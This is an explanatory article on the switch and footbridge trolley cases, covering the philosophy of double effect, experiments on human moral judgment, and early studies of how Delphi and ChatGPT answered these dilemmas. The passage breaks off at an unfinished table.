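# How language models judge the switch and footbridge cases

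## The two cases and the principles that separate them

The trolley problem is a group of thought experiments in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several. In the two best-known cases, most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, even though the death toll is the same. Since the early 2020s, researchers have put both cases to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know whether the models' answers differ in the same way, and whether those answers depend on the number of deaths, the use of a death as a means to save others, bodily force, physical contact, or recall of a famous puzzle from the training text.

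The cases suit that purpose because philosophers designed them to distinguish between moral theories. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares them to scientific experiments, with artificial details chosen so that one theory permits an act that another forbids.

### The same arithmetic twice

The switch case originated in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought it was clear that the driver should steer towards the one man. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives the decision to a bystander instead. The trolley's brakes have failed, its driver has fainted, and the bystander is standing next to a switch that would send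 it onto a side track, where one workman cannot get out of the way. Most later studies use the bystander version, and the case is named after the switch.

Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander to challenge Foot's explanation of the tram case. Foot had argued that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. On this view, the driver should kill as few people as possible because he will kill someone either way. A surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to supply organs for five dying ones, because the alternative is only a failure to help. Thomson's bystander, like the surgeon, kills nobody by doing nothing. If the bystander may still turn the trolley, as Thomson thought, then killing one cannot always be worse than letting five die.

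Thomson introduced the footbridge case in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) and returned to it in the 1985 paper. You are standing on a footbridge, and a trolley is about to pass beneath you toward five workmen. Only a heavy weight in its path would stop it, and the only one within reach is a very fat man leaning over the railing. With a small shove, he would fall onto the track and the trolley would hit him and stop, killing him but sparing the five. Thomson reported that everyone who heard the case thought the shove was impermissible.

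In both cases, five people die if the agent does nothing and one dies if the agent acts. Acting saves a net four lives each time, so a judge who looked only at the death toll would have to answer both cases alike. The difference between acting and standing by does not separate the cases either, since in both the agent kills one person by acting or lets five die by doing nothing. Omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action, would count against both the diversion and the push. Whatever separates the cases must therefore lie in the manner of harm, meaning how the one death comes about.

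Some philosophers reject both pushing the man and diverting the trolley. Thomson came to that view in 2008, and Kamm sets out part of the reasoning. Suppose the switch had a third setting that would send the trolley into the bystander. A bystander who is unwilling to die, and has no duty to, may not make the workman die instead. Thomson concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley in the ordinary switch case either.

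### Double effect, condition by condition

Philosophers most often try to separate the two cases with the doctrine of double effect, traditionally traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong as an intended means. A harm is a means if the good result comes about through it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the good result does not depend on it.

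The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces Joseph Mangan's 1949 statement of four conditions, all of which an act must meet. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote a similar list in formal logic so that a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from axioms) could check a case against it. They checked both trolley cases this way, with two people in danger instead of the usual five.

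First, the act itself must be good or neutral, apart from its effects. Turning a trolley onto another track easily meets this condition, but it is less clear whether the push does. Thomson held that shoving a man off a footbridge infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, and on that view the push arguably fails. In the formal version, an act passes unless the axioms imply that it is forbidden, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's axioms don't imply that pushing is forbidden. Someone therefore has to list the forbidden acts beforehand, and that list alone can determine the verdict.

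The agent must also intend the good effect and not the harm. A bystander at the switch meets this condition, since he would be glad if the workman jumped clear. Foot made the same point about the tram driver: if the man on the track found a foothold at the side of the tunnel, the driver would not get off and kill him with a crowbar. The push is harder to classify because the answer depends on how narrowly the agent's aim is described. The agent needs the man's body in front of the trolley, but the five would be just as safe if the man survived the collision. The agent might therefore claim to intend only the blocking and merely foresee the death. Foot thought such a claim ridiculous. In her example, cavers dynamite a fat man stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, then say they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. The problem of closeness is where to draw the line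 between an aim and a harm that lies very close to it, and no solution has won general agreement.

Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further a purpose through their involvement, instead of asking about their deaths. The push meets this condition, but the diversion does not. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid the dispute. Their program derives the agent's intention from a duty to save the two people on the track. That intention includes nothing about the third person, so the push passes the test of intention.

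The two cases differ in causal order. The push in the footbridge case violates only the condition that the good effect may not come about by means of the harm. By Thomson's simple test, an agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one vanished just before the agent started. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mechanise much the same idea. They start with all the statements that describe a situation, which together imply a harm and a later benefit, and remove every statement that mentions a person or thing involved in the harm. If the remaining statements imply that the benefit no longer occurs, the harm was a means to it. In the switch case, with the person on the side track removed, the trolley still leaves the main track and the five live. In the footbridge case, with the person who is pushed removed, nothing blocks the trolley and the five die. Govindarajulu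 and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition is far from perfect, and it gives less natural results when harm and benefit involve the same object. But it explains the whole difference between the cases by their causal structure, without appealing to the agent's state of mind.

The remaining requirement is proportion, meaning that the good must be weighty enough to make up for the harm. The program counts each death as minus one and requires a net benefit above 0.5, so saving two lives against one death is enough. Both cases save five people and kill one, for a net benefit of four, so both meet the requirement.

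The doctrine also has trouble with what it permits. Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. As in the switch case, one person would die as a side effect of saving five, yet making the gas seems wrong. A ban on using harm as a means can explain at most why the push is worse than the diversion, not why the diversion is permissible.

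### Force and contact

The push and the diversion also differ in ways unrelated to double effect. The person who pushes uses their own strength, touches the victim, stands next to him, and moves a person, while the bystander moves a trolley. Someone who accepts the diversion but rejects the push could be responding to any of these differences.

Greene, Cushman and colleagues isolated one such feature in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009) and named it personal force. They define it as present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that acts directly on the victim, as in pushing. Contact means only that the agent's body touches the victim's. Pushing the man by hand involves both, so the standard footbridge case cannot be used to separate their effects on moral judgment.

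Three further cases can tell these principles apart. In the trapdoor case, the man stands on a trapdoor in the footbridge, and the agent throws a switch that drops him into the trolley's path. His death is still a means of stopping the trolley, but the agent neither touches nor pushes him. In the pole case, the agent pushes him off with a pole, using personal force without touching him. *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016) calls these two cases *footbridge switch* and *footbridge pole*. In the loop case, which Thomson devised in 1985, the agent diverts the trolley as in the switch case, but the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits the one person on the side track.

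Four simple rules give different patterns of verdicts across the five cases. "Push" is the standard footbridge case.

| Rule | Switch | Loop | Trapdoor | Pole | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count deaths only | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Forbid harm as a means | Accept | Reject (disputed) | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Forbid personal force | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
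| Forbid contact | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Real respondents may weigh several features at once, in which case endorsement would fall gradually from left to right rather than drop at a single column. The table also can't separate a rule against personal force alone from a rule against personal force *used on someone as a means*, because both give the same verdict in all five cases. Separating them requires a case in which force kills as a side effect, such as one where the agent, rushing along the footbridge to reach a switch, knocks a bystander off it.

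Philosophers disagree about whether force should count at all. Kamm describes a case similar to the trapdoor case, in which a trolley driver presses a button and a device topples the fat man off the bridge, and finds it as impermissible as the surgeon's killing. Kamm used a device to reject the idea that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong.

### Why philosophers dispute the loop

Many philosophers think it is permissible to act in the loop case but not in the trapdoor case, although a plain reading of the table implies the same verdict for both. In each case, the agent doesn't touch or push anyone, and the trolley stops only because it hits somebody.

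Thomson's argument adds a stretch of track to the ordinary switch case, so that the track behind the one workman curves round to the five. Thomson granted that some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley in this version, but argued that extra track cannot make a major moral difference, so the agent may still turn it. Yet the agent now needs the workman to stop the trolley, because without him it would run round the loop and kill the five. If turning the trolley is permissible here, then harming someone as a means is sometimes permissible, and a ban on doing so cannot be what makes the push in the footbridge case wrong.

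The argument depends on the judgment that the loop diversion is permissible. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, observes that most moral philosophers who have given a view share this judgment, whereas respondents to a large online test split about evenly. Otsuka also points to a flaw in the original layout. If the five were absent, the trolley would go round the other way and kill the one, so the five shield him just as he shields them. A version without this flaw has to stipulate that the trolley would run on harmlessly if the five were absent.

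Thomson replaced the ban on using a person as a means with a different explanation. The bystander redirects an existing threat toward fewer people, and turning the trolley would wrong nobody if the trolley happened to miss. Toppling a man off a bridge, however, wrongs him whether or not anything hits him. Thomson applied this even to an agent who only wobbles the handrail the man is leaning on, because the plan works only if the wobble topples him. By the same reasoning, dropping him through a trapdoor is no better than pushing him.

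Kamm tried to defend double effect by amending it into what *Intricate Ethics* (2007) calls the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes doing something *in order that* an effect occurs from doing it *because* the effect will occur. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) retells the example behind it. You want to give a party for fun, but only if you won't have to clean up alone. You expect your guests to feel indebted and help. You give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

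Kamm reads the loop the same way. The agent turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new threat, since the trolley would then reach them from behind, but the workman's body blocks it. So the agent turns the trolley because it will hit the workman, without intending that it hit him. As evidence, Kamm points out that the agent need not be willing to do anything extra to cause the collision. If the trolley were going to jump over the workman unless someone gave it another push, the agent could decline to push it. The agent could even turn the trolley and then run to pull him clear. Pushing the man off the footbridge is different because it helps the five only by putting him where the trolley will hit him.

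Liao doubts that anyone in the loop case has so narrow an aim. A trolley from behind would kill the five just as one from the front would, and the agent's purpose is surely to keep it from hitting them at all. I find this objection hard to answer. Liao also argues that a person can intend a result without being willing to try again. Someone who happens to notice that a tray of nuts would kill an enemy with a deadly allergy, and so passes it to him, intends to kill him even with no plan to try another way if he declines. Liao adds that even if the distinction holds, relying on the workman's body to remove an obstacle still takes advantage of him.

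In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) grants that it may be unrealistic to suppose the agent aims only to get the trolley off its present course.

The formal version exposes a related weakness. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat triple effect as the doctrine without its condition on means, so that a harm may serve as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. But in their simulation the push fails only that condition, so triple effect would permit the push too. To forbid it, triple effect needs a fuller account of what the agent intends, which is what Liao and Kamm disagree about.

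A verdict on the loop case therefore has to be interpreted alongside a verdict on the trapdoor case. Rejecting both fits a strict ban on using harm as a means. Accepting both fits a rule about force or contact, or simply counting lives. Thomson's and Kamm's accounts both predict accepting the loop but rejecting the trapdoor.

### Getting a verdict from a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split a very large body of writing into words and word fragments called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. The writing includes the trolley papers and many retellings of them, so a model can produce the expected pair of answers without applying any rule in the table. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. This stage, called post-training,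 uses sample replies and scores that people, other models or automatic checks give to the model's own replies. Reasoning models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

To get a verdict, a researcher sends the model a story and a question, and often restricts the reply to yes or no, or to a number on a scale. The wording of the question matters, because many people think that the bystander *may* turn the trolley but not that the bystander *must*. The same question can get a yes on one run and a no on the next, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software usually samples from those probabilities. Researchers therefore ask it many times, often with reworded stories and with the answer options in both orders, and report the share of replies that endorse the act. The switch–footbridge gap is the share endorsing the diversion minus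 the share endorsing the push. If a model endorsed the diversion in 90 of 100 runs and the push in 30 of 100, the gap would be 60 percentage points. Such a gap would be evidence against pure death-counting, but it would fit a ban on using a person as a means, on force or on contact equally well, and researchers would need the loop, trapdoor and pole cases to distinguish between those bans.

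## What experiments on people found

Psychologists tested people on the loop, trapdoor and pole cases years before anyone tested a language model on them. Their results are the standard for judging whether a model's verdicts are human-like. People's answers vary a good deal with who is asked and how the question is worded, so the standard is more the pattern of answers across cases than a single percentage.

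### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) reported two brain-imaging studies of people judging moral dilemmas. Much of the later research starts from these studies. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain, and divided the dilemmas into 21 personal and 19 impersonal ones. In a personal dilemma, such as the footbridge case, the agent seriously harms a particular person, and the harm doesn't come from deflecting an existing threat. The switch case counts as impersonal because the bystander only diverts the trolley. People showed more activity in brain regions linked to emotion when they judged personal dilemmas, and the team argued that this emotional engagement influences people's verdicts.

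In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) then looked at difficult personal dilemmas, where saving more people requires a personal harm. People used brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control to resolve these dilemmas. The two papers support the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which holds that an automatic emotional response leads people to refuse to push, while slower, deliberate reasoning leads them to judge that five lives outweigh one. The switch case provokes a weaker emotional response, so the reasoning usually prevails.

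Brain scans can show that emotion accompanies a verdict, but not that it causes the verdict. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex provide stronger evidence, because they endorse sacrificing one person to save others more often than other people do. Experiments that try to weaken deliberate reasoning, for example with time limits or a second mental task, provide weaker support for the theory. Across published experiments, the pooled effect on verdicts is in the predicted direction but is not statistically significant.

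In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) told critics that the theory and the distinction are independent. The theory is about how a mind reaches a verdict, and the distinction is about which features of a story change that verdict. Verdicts alone, whether from a person or a model, are mainly evidence about those features. The 2001 sorting of dilemmas was too coarse for studying them, because it lumped together all the features that distinguish pushing the man from diverting the trolley.

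### Three principles and the reasons people give

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, changed one feature of a story at a time. They analysed answers from 332 volunteers on a website. The average participant was 37, and a quarter had studied some moral philosophy. Each volunteer rated 32 short stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each of three principles: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it.

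Four of the stories involve a runaway boxcar and a man on a footbridge. Frank pushes the man into its path. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man into its path. Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would have kept the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar onto a side track, and the same lever happens to drop a man in front of it there. Participants rated Jeff's inaction 0.70 points more permissible than Evan's action. They rated Dennis's action 0.50 points above Evan's, and Evan's 1.07 points above Frank's. The same people rated all four, so these differences can be added, which puts Dennis's action 1.57 points above Frank's. About two thirds of that difference came from replacing the push with a lever.

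The principles also held outside trolley cases. Ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction in 17 of the 18 pairs, and the exception was a contact pair whose average ratings differed by a tenth of a point. Each principle had six pairs. The action principle (omission bias) had the largest average effect, at about 0.9 points, compared with a little under half a point for each of the other two. However, omission bias cannot account for the gap between the switch and footbridge cases.

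Cushman and colleagues next showed participants pairs of stories they had rated differently and asked them why. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. Participants' explanations were sufficient 81 percent of the time for action and omission and 60 percent for contact, but only 32 percent for means and side effects. In 22 percent of the explanations for the means pairs, participants were unsure how to justify their ratings, and in 17 percent they denied that the stories differed morally. Participants who named contact often then rejected it as a justification. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive", and added that this view was hard to justify now.

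*A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) found that verdicts in a large web sample fitted the doctrine of double effect and varied little with age, gender, education or religion. Together, the two studies suggest that people apply a distinction between means and side effects that most cannot put into words. People's explanations are therefore weak evidence of why they reached their verdicts.

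### Contact or force

Frank's push differs from Evan's lever in both force and contact. Greene and colleagues tried to separate the two in a 2009 study. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, paid them three dollars each, and gave each person only one version of the footbridge case, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit another. In every version, a workman with a heavy backpack is on the footbridge, and a bystander named Joe can stop the trolley with the workman's body.

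The push version had 154 participants, and the pole version, which involved force but no contact, had 72. The trapdoor case had a nearby version, with Joe and the switch next to the workman (160 participants), and a remote version, with both at a distance (82 participants). The paper reports 620 participants in total, but these four groups add up to 468.

Participants rated how morally acceptable Joe's action was on a nine-point scale. The average ratings, as given in the reprint in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, were 3.89 for the push, 4.15 for the pole, 5.14 for the nearby trapdoor and 5.02 for the remote one. Replacing hands with a pole raised the average by about a quarter of a point, which was not statistically significant. Replacing the pole with a nearby trapdoor raised it by about one point (0.40 standard deviations), which was statistically significant. Moving Joe further away made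 almost no difference.

The pole group had only 72 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of contact. A second experiment found an even smaller effect. Ninety-one people recruited online judged a man who forces a passenger off an overloaded speedboat to save five swimmers. On the seven-point scale, they gave him 2.28 for pushing the passenger with his hands, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.30 for accelerating so that the passenger tumbled off the back. Greene and colleagues concluded that the earlier contact effect was really due to personal force.

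Greene and colleagues also tested whether people reject the push because they doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley, and so expect six deaths instead of one. They dropped 31 people who could not or would not suspend disbelief, and asked the rest how they thought Joe's plan would turn out in real life. Those who expected it to go worse than described gave lower ratings, but the effect of force remained after the analysis took these expectations into account. The expectations are hard to interpret, since a person who has just condemned the push may then look for a practical reason against it.

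### Force matters when the harm is a means

In all four footbridge versions the workman is used as a means, so they cannot show whether force matters when a death is a side effect. Greene and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 366 people and four new stories. One was the loop case, and another added a heavy weight behind the man on the side track, so that the weight stops the trolley and his death is a side effect. In the other two, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in the way. Joe either accidentally runs into him while hurrying and knocks him off, or deliberately pushes him aside to get past.

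The team also sorted the 19 stories about harmful actions in Cushman and colleagues' data by the same two features. The table gives the average ratings from both analyses.

| Stories | Means | Side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new stories, no personal force (nine-point scale) | about 5.9 | about 5.9 | about 0 |
| Four new stories, personal force | 4.98 | 6.25 | 1.27 |
| 19 earlier stories, no personal force (seven-point scale) | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
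| 19 earlier stories, personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |

In both sets of stories, the difference in the last column is about a point larger when there is force, so people were not simply deducting one fixed amount for force and another for using someone as a means. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on whether the other is present. Force made no significant difference when the death was a side effect. Joe's accidental collision received the highest rating of the four new stories, even though he knocks a man to his death with his own body. That result is hard to explain with a rule that simply forbids contact or force.

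The analysis of the new stories found no effect of using someone as a means without force, while the analysis of the earlier stories found a modest, statistically significant one. Part of the dispute over the loop case may come from wording. Some earlier studies had found the loop diversion less acceptable than the version with the weight, but only their loop story called the victim himself a "heavy object". Greene and colleagues, following a suggestion by other psychologists, think this phrase produced the difference.

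Greene and colleagues count the story in which Joe pushes the man aside as intended harm, because Joe has to push him to reach the switch. By Thomson's test, however, the man is not a means, since Joe would have saved the five more easily if the man had vanished beforehand. Greene and colleagues themselves note that the push is necessary but the resulting harm, strictly speaking, is not. The new experiment therefore shows that people judge a deliberate push to be worse than an accidental collision, but not quite that force makes the use of a person worse. The 19 earlier stories are better evidence for that claim, though only three of them combine force with harm as a means.

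No combination of force and using the victim as a means explains all of people's responses. The loop and trapdoor cases both use the victim as a means without force, yet the loop diversion averaged about 5.9 and the trapdoors about 5.1. Greene concedes in *Solving the Trolley Problem* that the theory does not explain this difference. Thomson's view predicts that the loop would rate higher, but it also implies that the trapdoor is no better than the push, and Greene's participants rated the trapdoor a point higher. People also recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger applies no personal force to the target.

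### The size of the means effect across studies

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) pooled 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. Every study compared a harm that serves as a means with one that is a side effect. In some studies, such as those comparing the footbridge case with the switch case, only the means story involved bodily contact. In the others, the two stories did not differ in this way.

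When each person rated both kinds of story, the average difference was 0.71 standard deviations with the added contact and 0.24 without it. When different people rated each kind, the differences were 0.99 and 0.41. For yes-or-no answers, Feltz and May report odds ratios, which divide the odds of a yes to the side-effect story by the odds of a yes to the means story. The ratio was 2.18 without contact. They print 19.48 for stories with contact, but this must be an error, because the number it was calculated from lies outside its own confidence interval. The interval and the test statistic both fit a ratio of about 7.

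If 80 percent of people accept a killing as a side effect, a ratio of 2.18 implies that about 65 percent would accept the same killing as a means, and a ratio of 7 implies about 36 percent. The ratio of 2.18 is the better measure of the distinction between means and side effect, because the ratio of 7 also includes the effect of contact and usually of force. Using a death as a means therefore accounts for a real but modest part of the gap between the switch and footbridge cases. The pooled data cannot separate these factors well enough to confirm the interaction that Greene and colleagues reported, since two independent penalties added together would produce the same totals.

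Results from individual studies of the loop case vary widely around these averages. Feltz and May list four in which 48, 56, 77 and 89 percent of participants found the loop diversion permissible. In the two studies with the highest approval, exactly as many participants accepted the version in which the death was a side effect. Feltz and May suspect that studies finding no difference were too small to detect one of this size.

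They also consider a more generous reading of the doctrine of double effect. Contact may help people notice that someone is being used, much as open eyes help a person see that an object is red, without being part of the reason for the verdict. The pooled results fit this reading, but it is hard to reconcile with what the doctrine's defenders usually assume, that the distinction is easy to see.

### The same order in 42 countries

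*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people, collected through a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Each person saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order, with pictures of the two outcomes, and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" On average across countries, 81 percent chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. The three cases ranked in this order in every country.

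A gap of 30 percentage points between the switch and footbridge cases is much smaller than some found earlier. Feltz and May give 85 percent for the switch and 12 percent for the footbridge as an example of typical results, a gap of 73 points. Nearly all of the difference between the two gaps comes from the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues mention research in which acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45 and 60 percent among people born after 1990. Their own sample was also young, with three quarters of the roughly 20,000 visitors who filled in a survey under 32. Three quarters were men, and 73 percent had been to college. The wording may also matter, since asking what someone *should* do forces a choice, while asking what is permissible does not.

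Countries differed more in how readily people accepted the sacrifice than in how they ranked the cases. Awad and colleagues found less willingness to sacrifice in places where people have few chances to find new friends and partners, and suggest that expressing an unpopular view is riskier there. They attribute the shared ranking to basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this. Results from outside industrial societies are mixed. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined to utilitarian verdicts than Canadians were, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance in a farming population in Nicaragua.

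The website's three cases cannot separate the effect of personal force from the effect of using someone as a means. To separate them, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments in 45 countries, and reported the results in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. Personal force lowered ratings in all three of their cultural groupings, Western, Eastern and Southern. The interaction between force and intention appeared clearly in the Western countries, but the evidence for it in the Eastern and Southern ones was inconclusive and depended on which participants the analysis excluded. Whether a country was individualist or collectivist was not strongly associated with its verdicts. The effect of force is therefore a safer finding to test a model against than the interaction.

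### What a willingness to sacrifice measures

Researchers often call the choice to kill one person and save five utilitarian, and Guy Kahane has led the objection to reading much into that label. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, pointed out that utilitarianism requires far more than a willingness to sacrifice someone else, because people must also count a stranger's welfare equally with their own and give things up accordingly. In their studies, people who endorsed such sacrifices showed no more of this impartial concern in other situations, and they tended to score higher on antisocial traits. Someone may therefore approve of pushing the man off the footbridge out of strong concern for the five or because they have little aversion to harming him.

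Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They use "utilitarian" for any judgment that favours the greater good, whatever the motive, and they found that philosophers who hold consequentialist views were especially likely to endorse the sacrifices. For ordinary respondents they turned to process dissociation, a method that adds dilemmas in which the harm does *not* bring about a better outcome. It estimates two tendencies from how often a person rejects harm:

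- Concern for outcomes, U = (share rejected when harm brings no net benefit) − (share rejected when it does).
- Aversion to harm, D = (share rejected when harm brings a net benefit) ÷ (1 − U).

Two people might each endorse 70 percent of the sacrifices that save more lives, while one also endorses 60 percent of the harms that bring no net benefit and the other only 10 percent. The first person has a U of 0.10 and a D of 0.33. The second has a U of 0.60 and a D of 0.75, which indicates both more concern for outcomes (U) and more aversion to causing harm (D). Using this method, Conway and colleagues found that antisocial traits were associated with a weaker aversion to harm, not with a stronger concern for outcomes.

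The reply supports the claim that concern for lives contributes to these verdicts, but it concedes Kahane's practical point that researchers cannot tell from a single rate of endorsement how much of it comes from that concern. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* raises the same ambiguity about force. People may rate the push lower because it repels them more, because they think less about the lives it saves, or both. Likewise, a model that endorses the push may be weighing five lives against one or may object to very little, and researchers cannot tell which from five-for-one dilemmas alone.

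### What a model would have to match

The order of the cases is the easiest human result for a model to match. People endorse the switch diversion most, then the loop diversion, then dropping the man through a trapdoor, and they endorse the pole and push cases least, at similar rates. Very different models could produce that order, including one that endorses every diversion and rejects every push. Such a model would have a switch–footbridge gap of 100 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 to 73 in the human samples. Percentages also measure different things in the two settings, since human studies count people and model studies often count repeated runs of a single model.

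To match people's judgments, a model must also get the size of each feature's effect right. When there is no force or contact, making the harm a means rather than a side effect should lower the model's approval only a little, roughly from 80 to 65 percent. Replacing a trapdoor with a pole should lower it by about the same amount, since both effects are roughly 0.4 standard deviations when different people judge each story. Replacing the pole with bare hands should barely change it.

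The interaction between force and whether the death is a means or a side effect is the most demanding requirement, and the switch and footbridge cases alone cannot test it. A test needs at least four stories, one for each combination of the two factors. A model that judges as Western participants do would object most to the story in which the agent uses force and the death is a means. It would judge fatally colliding with someone on the way to the switch about as leniently as diverting the trolley.

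## The first machine verdicts, 2021 to 2023

None of the early tests of language models used four matched stories of that kind. The first gave a single system both the switch and footbridge cases, and another asked a chatbot in general terms about sacrificing one person to save five. In 2023, researchers first estimated the separate effects of bodily force and of using a death as a means on a model's verdicts. All the models tested are now several generations old.

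### Delphi's answers to the two cases

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model built to judge short descriptions of everyday situations. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments from five crowdsourced collections, and gave it no general principles such as a ban on killing. Anyone could type a situation into a web page and get a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short phrase such as "It's rude".

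Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, asked whether Delphi had picked up general principles from its training examples. They first gave it questionnaires written for people, including the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two attitudes: that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that harming someone can be right if it serves a greater good. Delphi's answers fitted the first attitude on every item and the second on none. Delphi also gave firmer verdicts on actions than on failures to act. For example, it called torturing an innocent person to stop a deadly bomb wrong, but labelled not torturing him discretionary rather than good.

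Fraser and colleagues predicted that Delphi would reject pulling the switch, but it answered "It's ok". It answered "It's not ok" to the footbridge case, so both verdicts matched those of most people. They also tried eight other dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save the rest, including one about a crying baby and one set on a submarine. Delphi rejected the sacrifice in all eight, so the switch case was the only one of the ten in which it approved.

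A model that only counted deaths would have accepted the push from the footbridge. Delphi's developers had already shown that it rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. But as Fraser and colleagues point out, someone who thinks both acts are wrong would rank them the same way, so the comparison could not show which principle Delphi followed.

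Fraser and colleagues suggest that the violence of "push him", compared with "pull the switch", may have affected Delphi's judgments, but they didn't test this because they gave each case in only one wording. Their questionnaires show that small changes of wording could produce contradictory answers. For example, Delphi's answers disagreed both with the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and with the claim that such an action *may* be wrong.

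Delphi also gave negative verdicts very readily. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 breaches of social convention that people had rated as odd but not immoral, and it labelled 11 of them wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Its rejection of the push is therefore weak evidence that its verdict depended on the use of force or on using someone as a means.

These answers came from version 1.0.4, and Delphi's verdicts could change between versions. The developers had updated the software after users posted examples of its mistakes. They also collected new human annotations for a successor, Delphi+, according to the contributor notes in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi. Later researchers mostly tested general-purpose chatbots, which nobody had trained specifically to give moral verdicts.

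### ChatGPT as a moral adviser

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested its moral advice two weeks later. The team asked in general terms whether one life should be given up for five, without describing the switch or footbridge case. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. An earlier version, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), adds that the first answer favoured the sacrifice and that later answers varied as the team reworded the question and kept asking.

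The study therefore does not measure whether ChatGPT judged the switch and footbridge cases differently. Its questions left out how the one person would die, so the answers cannot show whether the manner of harm mattered. The paper also does not report how often ChatGPT gave each answer, but it does show that one reply from the early ChatGPT did not reliably predict the next.

For their main experiment, Krügel and colleagues used six of ChatGPT's answers, three for the sacrifice and three against it. They recruited 1,851 US residents online and showed each of them one answer with either the switch or the footbridge case. Half the conditions named ChatGPT as the source, and half credited the same text to an unnamed "moral advisor". The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was.

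The advice changed participants' verdicts on both cases, more strongly on the footbridge. Among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 percent thought the push was right after reading an argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25 percent after reading one against it. Yet 80 percent of participants said they would have given the same verdict without any advice.

The 38-point gap is between people who received opposite advice. Every group received advice, so the experiment can't show how far either answer moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. Krügel and colleagues also excluded 59 percent of their participants based on answers to questions asked after the verdict, which could have made the remaining groups differ in ways unrelated to the advice.

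A second experiment in May 2023 found almost the same pattern in a larger sample. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) analyses the judgments of 1,269 people on the footbridge case. Some read ChatGPT's recommendation with its supporting argument, and others read only the recommendation. The table gives the percentage who thought the push was right.

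| Experiment and named source | Advice for the sacrifice | Advice against |
|---|---|---|
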